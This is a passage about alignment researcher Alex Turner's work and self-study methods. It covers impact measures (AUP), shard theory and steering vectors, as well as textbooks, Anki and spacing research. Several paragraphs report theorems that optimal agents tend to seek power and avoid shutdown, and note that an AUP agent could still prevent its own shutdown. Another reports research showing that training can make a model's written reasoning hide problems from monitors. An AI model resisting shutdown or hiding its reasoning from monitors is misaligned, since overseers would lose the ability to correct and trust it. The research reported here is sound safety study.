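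The proof starts with any assignment of rewards under which shutting down is best and exchanges the off state's reward with A's, which makes staying on better. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so staying on is best under at least as many assignments as shutting down is. Turner and colleagues prove this for a wide class of environments in which the possibilities after one action include a copy of the possibilities after another. They apply it to Pac-Man, where a player who dies is stuck on one final screen but a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make staying alive best, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

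The theorems make the strong assumptions that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent always knows which state it is in and behaves optimally. The shutdown results apply to agents that maximise long-run average reward. "Most" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with every arrangement counted equally, whereas real designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. They also had not shown when an agent's search for power would take power away from people.

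Turner's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results from optimal behaviour to many other ways of making decisions. The results apply, roughly, when changing the decision-maker's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more outcomes require power than not, then most settings lead to power-seeking. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brought together the work on AUP and power. It has 281 theorems by Turner's count.

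### The mathematics in the papers

Turner says the research used real analysis, and the appendix to the AUP paper has examples. AUP agents learn their attainable utilities by trial and error, so Turner and colleagues had to show that the penalty converges as the estimates improve. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals and the penalty should end up within 0.6 of its limit. The penalty has 30 terms, each the difference between two estimates. Once every estimate is within 0.01 of its limit, each term is off by at most 0.02, and the whole penalty by at most 0.6. The same argument works for any tolerance, however small. Tao's *Analysis I* is largely practice in this kind of proof.

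The next proof in the appendix, about the full AUP reward, is valid but longer than necessary. Its chosen tolerance already gives the required bound, but a loose step makes the bound slightly too large, so the proof needs a further adjustment. This flaw is much milder than the slips in the textbook posts.

The power-seeking paper also uses linear algebra. It represents a course of action as a vector that records how much time the agent spends in each state, so its value is that vector multiplied by the vector of rewards. Both papers use the standard framework of reinforcement learning, which Turner had studied in Sutton and Barto. Neither depends in any obvious way on the computability and logic that MIRI listed among the basics. The books that mattered most for these papers were mainly from outside the guide.

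### How close this was to agent foundations

Impact measures appear mainly in the second of MIRI's two agendas, the 2016 one on machine learning. They are one of its eight topics, and another is how to remove an agent's incentives to gain resources or resist shutdown. The older agent foundations agenda has no separate topic for impact. Its closest topic is corrigibility, which includes the puzzle about the shutdown button. AUP penalises an agent both for causing its own shutdown and for preventing it, and Turner and colleagues cite MIRI's paper on corrigibility. But AUP does not solve the puzzle, because an agent with enough to gain from staying on would accept the penalty and prevent its shutdown.

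The work is further from decision theory and logical uncertainty. AUP compares acting with doing nothing, so it needs a counterfactual, as the guide's toy program did. But its framework already provides one, because the agent is separate from its environment and the environment has a rule for what follows each action. The power-seeking theorems assume that the agent has already found the best policy, so they do not involve logical uncertainty.

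Like work in agent foundations, the theorems concern ideal agents that nobody has built. They also follow earlier work by MIRI researchers, including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares's 2016 paper on resource acquisition. Turner is best described as having entered a neighbouring field through a university group and used the tools of reinforcement learning to work on some of the same worries.

### From theory to trained networks

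In early 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, began to doubt that it made sense to ask what single goal an AI system would have. In their alternative, shard theory, many influences called shards shape the decisions of people and trained networks, and different situations activate different shards. For example, most people care more about a friend in the room than one far away. Shard theory attributes this to the situations in which people learned to care.

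Turner moved to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong and partly because AI was advancing fast. His first experiments were on a network trained to find cheese in a maze. His team found that they could often send the network to a place they chose by changing one number inside it. They also computed how the cheese changed the network's internal activity. When they subtracted this difference, the "cheese vector", the network largely ignored the cheese.

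The same approach worked on language models. The team recorded a model's internal activity on the words "Love" and "Hate" and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it wrote about something else made the text more positive. These steering vectors inspired dozens of follow-up papers, but Turner and a colleague later failed to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini models with them.

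After the PhD, Turner was a postdoc at CHAI, and by November 2023 was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. One project there trained models to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue. For example, the cue before a question about 2 + 2 might present a wrong option as the one a maths expert usually picks. Turner also supervised junior researchers. Some of them showed that training a model to produce harmless-looking answers can make its written reasoning look harmless too, which hides problems from anyone monitoring that reasoning.

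In October 2024, Turner looked back fondly on the work on impact measures but thought that AI had developed differently than expected. In 2018, Turner had expected powerful AI to come from robots and agents trained in simulated games, not from language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean. A robot built on one might break a vase by accident, but it would hardly take a request to clean the room as permission to smash things. Turner wrote that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. AUP might one day make AI agents check with people before drastic actions, but simply asking them to check might be enough.

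*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by replacing attainable utilities with scores of any kind and adjusting λ as the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur.

Turner was harsher about the power-seeking papers. Turner was still proud of the mathematics, but had come to think the papers were wrong to treat reward as the agent's goal, because reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming something the network pursues. The theorems are therefore a poor guide to what training will produce, and Turner sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper so it would stop misleading people.

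Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 after Google signed a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay of 15 July 2026, Turner objected that the contract had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner has since campaigned for slower AI development. In October, Turner urged leading companies to slow their largest training runs so that safety research could catch up, as EconoTimes reported in *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026).

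## What Turner and others later said about the method

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Turner argued for studying mathematics before it is needed, answering the objection that it would be better to learn it while working on alignment problems. Turner had already made progress on impact measures by learning that way, but wrote that "concept-shaped holes are impossible to notice". For example, only someone who had already studied information theory would realise when it offered a helpful way of looking at a problem. Turner also expected mathematical training to make thinking more rigorous in general.

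In early 2021 Turner took nearly the opposite view in *Lessons I’ve Learned from Self-Teaching*, a post advising other people who study alone. Turner had at first read whole textbooks for fear of missing a crucial concept, but now wrote that such concepts turn up everywhere, so a learner who has missed one will find out. For example, someone studying physics would not go twenty years without learning about force.

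The 2021 argument fits concepts that other people's work relies on. Turner, for example, returned to linear algebra after having trouble remembering what an eigenvalue was in a deep learning class. The 2018 argument fits ideas that nobody has yet applied to the problem. If no paper on a problem uses information theory, someone can understand every paper and never find out that information theory would have helped.

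The two posts also address different decisions, since Turner was defending the choice to study a subject at all in 2018 and advising people when to stop reading a book about it in 2021. Someone who knows the main ideas of information theory can probably recognise a problem that resembles something in it without having read the last third of a textbook, so a person who accepts both arguments would study many subjects and finish few of the books. Turner was doing roughly this by 2021, reading about quantum computing, elementary physics and higher mathematics at the same time, and was happy to learn things that would probably never be useful in research.

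Forgetting is a bigger problem for the 2018 argument. Studying a subject in advance helps only if the learner still remembers its main ideas when a relevant problem comes up, possibly years later.

### What Turner forgot

In 2021, Turner estimated having forgotten about 95% of the textbook content, but could still write proofs and read mathematics fairly quickly. Turner forgot definitions and theorems unless they were in regular use, as real analysis was in Turner's research. Turner once read a third of a graph theory textbook, returned to it four months later, and barely remembered the material that had been new.

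The 95% is an impression, and Turner reports no test of it. The best-documented case is integration by parts. Turner admitted in the linear algebra post of 2018 to having completely forgotten the technique, and planned a quick run through a calculus textbook. Turner brushed up on calculus in spring 2019. In early 2020 an interviewer asked for the integral of x log x, and Turner was stumped and failed the interview. The technique replaces the integral of u dv with uv minus the integral of v du. Taking u = log x and dv = x dx gives

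∫ x log x dx = (x²/2) log x − ∫ (x/2) dx = (x²/2) log x − x²/4,

plus a constant.

A commenter who had also forgotten the formula still solved the problem. Differentiating x² log x gives 2x log x + x, which is twice x log x plus an extra x. Halving x² log x and subtracting x²/4 to cancel the extra term gives the same answer. The commenter agreed with Turner about memory in general, but thought this question called for a deep sense of what the technique does.

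Turner once told another commenter that forgetting was not a serious problem. Leafing through *Linear Algebra Done Right*, Turner couldn't remember much about self-adjoint operators (in the real case, roughly those with symmetric matrices) but expected to be able to relearn them if necessary. Turner later replied that this underestimated the problem, because someone who starts an advanced subject has to relearn every forgotten fact it depends on. Someone working on reinforcement learning theory can ignore self-adjoint operators, but they are needed for quantum mechanics. Turner also habitually re-proved basic claims, such as the commutativity of addition, whenever a proof relied on them. This kept common ideas fresh but didn't help with rarer ones, such as correlated equilibrium in game theory, which Turner had understood and then forgotten.

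Turner read fewer books after the first months of 2018, and for a long time blamed a wrist injury from typing. In late 2020 Turner decided the real cause was forgetting, which had made the reading feel like a waste of time. By Turner's account, the gains in general mathematical skill also levelled off around the time of the injury, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed to the decline in reading.

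### The advice of 2021

The advice Turner considered most important was to use the flashcard program Anki and review every day. Turner had used it in college to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days. But Turner had failed to memorise dozens of lines of pseudocode with it and had never tried it for mathematics.

Anki shows each card again after longer and longer intervals, so a learner can keep adding cards without reviewing all of them every day. Suppose someone adds ten cards a day, and each card comes back 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on days after it was added. On day 100, 70 cards are due: the ones added 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 days earlier. On day 1,000, 100 cards are due, out of about ten thousand in the collection. Turner described the daily workload as constant, which is slightly optimistic because it does grow, though very slowly.

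Turner recommends short cards that hide a few words of a statement, and small examples that learners can work out in their heads. He advises rewriting any card that the learner gets wrong more than four times in its first week. A commenter under the post, apparently Turner, reports reviewing on 362 days of one year for an average of 19 minutes a day, or about 114 hours in total.

Turner gave four other pieces of advice:

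- Read several textbooks at once, so that each idea has time to settle before the next chapter builds on it. Turner had received this advice early on from Qiaochu Yuan, a mathematician and LessWrong member, and ignored it.
- Stop before the end. Turner thought that 20 to 40% of the concepts and exercises might give 80% of the benefit, and admitted to having finished books partly because it looked good on a résumé. A commenter replied that it is hard to know which exercises matter. People tend to skip the hardest ones, but the easy ones they finish are not necessarily the important ones.
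- Choose easier books. Someone who starts fluid mechanics without knowing partial differential equations has to learn the mathematics, the physical laws and their connection to real water all at once. An elementary book with no calculus can explain why logs float, and leave the equations for later.
- Accept approximate models. In 2019 Turner, who had spent two years of a PhD on computational chemistry, gave up on a high school chemistry textbook at chapter two. The book used a simplified model of electron shells and acknowledged that it was wrong, and Turner lost interest because the knowledge did not feel real.

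Turner guessed, without any measurement, that following this advice might have doubled the benefit of the studying. Turner already knew in 2018 that easier books were a good idea but did not act on it.

### The study Turner had cited

Turner could have found part of this advice in a paper that the linear algebra post quotes to support practising to mastery. *Increasing retention without increasing study time* (Rohrer and Pashler, 2007) reviews experiments on how long to study the same material in one session and how to divide a fixed amount of study time between sessions. Turner quoted only the part about the length of a session, stopping just before the sentence about dividing the time.

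*The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments on geography facts and word definitions, with 218 college students in all. In the word experiment, students learned ten definitions by testing themselves, going through the list either five or ten times. Those who went through it ten times scored noticeably better a week later, but after four weeks the advantage was almost undetectable. Similarly, in mathematics, students who practised nine problems of one type did no better than students who practised three, after either one week or four.

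Dividing the time made a large difference. In another experiment on the same type of problem, students took a test one week after their last practice session:

| Practice | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Four problems, split between two sessions a week apart | 74% |
| Four problems in one session | 49% |
| Two problems in one session | 46% |

The best gap between study sessions depends on how long the learner needs to remember the material. When people learned Swahili vocabulary and were tested 10 days later, a one-day gap was best. When they learned the names of obscure objects and were tested six months later, the best gap was about a month. In preliminary results from an online experiment with about 1,300 people, the best gap was roughly 10 to 30% of the time until the test, and a gap that was too short did more harm than one that was too long. By that estimate, a learner who wants to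 remember something for a year would do best to return to it after about five to sixteen weeks. Turner happened to come close to this when he went through *Computability and Logic* twice, several months apart.

*Avoidance of Overlearning Characterizes the Spacing Effect* (Rohrer, 2009) connected the two sets of results. Learners who spread out their practice spent fewer rounds repeating things they already knew, and the more of this repetition they avoided, the larger the benefit. Spacing may therefore work partly by preventing wasted practice, though the evidence is correlational.

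The 2007 paper directly supports Turner's advice about Anki. Rohrer and Pashler recommend spaced review, which the original routine had no plan for, and self-testing, as long as the learner sees the right answer after a mistake. Reading several books at once also fits their results, because it spreads the same number of hours on each book over more weeks. They don't address easier books or approximate models. Their evidence for stopping early is weak in Turner's case, because the nine practice problems were all of one type, while Axler's exercises mostly require different proofs, and Turner had already skipped those that seemed to teach nothing new.

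Spacing may also explain why Turner remembered some things and forgot others. Every new textbook required more proofs, so Turner kept practising them for many months. Most definitions in the linear algebra book came up for four weeks and then hardly at all. But the experiments tested vocabulary, facts and one simple type of mathematics problem, so applying them to proofs is an extrapolation.

### Studying to catch up

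Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022) covers the reasons for studying more than technique. Turner had wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the alignment researchers Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, who knew a lot about subjects such as general relativity and thermodynamics. Turner studied analysis, geometry and topology partly out of interest, but also because Turner felt in debt until able to match their knowledge. A list of prerequisites also gave Turner an obvious next step. By summer 2021 Turner had concluded that good thinking depends on how someone weighs evidence and decides where to look next, and that people can't learn this by working through a list of skills in order.

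Turner also regretted putting off forming a view of the alignment problem as a whole. In summer 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested putting together an end-to-end picture of it. Turner did not know where the subproblems would go in such a diagram, and decided reading more papers would gradually make this clear. In 2022 Turner called that a rationalisation, because nobody ever feels ready for the exercise. Proving theorems was more comfortable, and Turner thought in hindsight that the work on impact measures and power-seeking should have ended much earlier. One commenter disagreed about power-seeking, and said a formal paper was much better than the older essays for explaining the risk to machine learning researchers.

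The research guide had warned about a different problem, grinding through books for their own sake. Turner had started research within weeks, so the textbooks did not delay it. But neither the textbooks nor the theorems made Turner ask which research was most worth doing.

Another commenter doubted that studying the mathematics had been a mistake, whatever the motive. Turner agreed that the actions were not wrong, but thought the reasons mattered because rewards strengthen them. In Turner's account, wanting to be like Yudkowsky was a reason to learn mathematics, and the praise that followed on LessWrong made Turner more likely to act for that reason again. This is plausible, but it rests on introspection, and Turner had recently decided that introspection had given the wrong explanation for the decline in reading.

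A third commenter thought Turner was being too harsh, and that the social mistakes in the post were mostly normal ways of doing a PhD. The commenter argued that it makes sense to defer to others at first and less later, because a beginner who finds a paper confusing has usually misunderstood it, while an experienced researcher is more likely to have found an error. The commenter added that the field has some established knowledge by now, and that trying to catch up with productive people is a good way to learn it. The commenter worried that readers would take the post as advice to do the opposite from the start. This response addressed the complaint about catching up but not the one about the end-to-end picture.

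Trying to learn what the admired researchers knew may also have been a mistake. A commenter who loved studying science, and often used scientific analogies in research, guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful per hour. The commenter regretted any part in making others feel they had to know science, and reported that Nate Soares, who had learned a lot of physics, did not think it had helped his research much. This counts in favour of the guide Soares wrote, which covers mathematics and computer science but not physics.

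Turner remained proud of having learned a lot of mathematics, and said the largest improvement in ability came in 2018 and 2019, the years of the textbook posts.

### Other readers

Several other people who read the same books or tried Turner's advice have described how it went. These are individual accounts that people chose to write, and those who give up on a textbook early seldom post a review of it.

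Rafael Harth spent about a year on a topology textbook, then about three weeks on the second half of *Linear Algebra Done Right*, doing most of the exercises. Harth described the topology book as harder and longer, but the difference is still a reason not to judge learners by how fast they finish. After the book, linear algebra seemed structured and fairly intuitive to Harth, who had come away from two earlier courses seeing it as a large, disconnected set of results. Harth also wrote that he would certainly not forget what a normal operator is. Turner forgot self-adjoint operators, a special case of normal operators from the same chapter, but Harth was writing soon after reading it.

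Readers found mistakes in Harth's review, as they had in Turner's. Given vectors x and y, one can write x = ay + z, where a is a number and z is perpendicular to y. Harth had written x = y + az instead. If x = (2, 2) and y = (0, 1), every vector perpendicular to y has second coordinate 0, so y + az has second coordinate 1 and can't equal x. Harth had used the result in a proof and later misremembered it.

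David Udell's *Linear Algebra Done Right, Axler* is a brisk walkthrough of the book's highlights, closer to what Turner recommended in 2021. Udell gives no exercise count or study time, so the results are hard to compare. He also made a mistake that a reader caught, writing that an operator has a negative determinant when it flips all the vectors. Reversing every vector in a plane is a half-turn, and its determinant is (−1) × (−1) = 1. A negative determinant means the operator turns the plane over, like a sheet of paper.

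Jay Bailey, a software engineer who moved into AI safety, also studied the book. He found in 2023 that it helped with interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because it taught him what a basis really is. But he thought it was far more rigorous than he needed, and that he would have done better to build on his engineering skills than to work on his weak mathematics. Those engineering skills got him a job evaluating AI models for the UK government.

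People on LessWrong were still linking to Turner's 2021 advice in July 2025 and March 2026, but some readers never got spaced repetition to work. One reviewer of *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* endorsed the other four pieces of advice and still thought about them, but had tried several times to build a flashcard habit and failed each time, even after working out what had gone wrong before. Another commenter reviewed 100 to 200 cards nearly every day for months and found that much of the material didn't stick, while things learned through deep understanding did. The second account is better evidence against Turner's advice because the commenter kept up the habit, though they did not say how the cards were written or test the two approaches on the same material.
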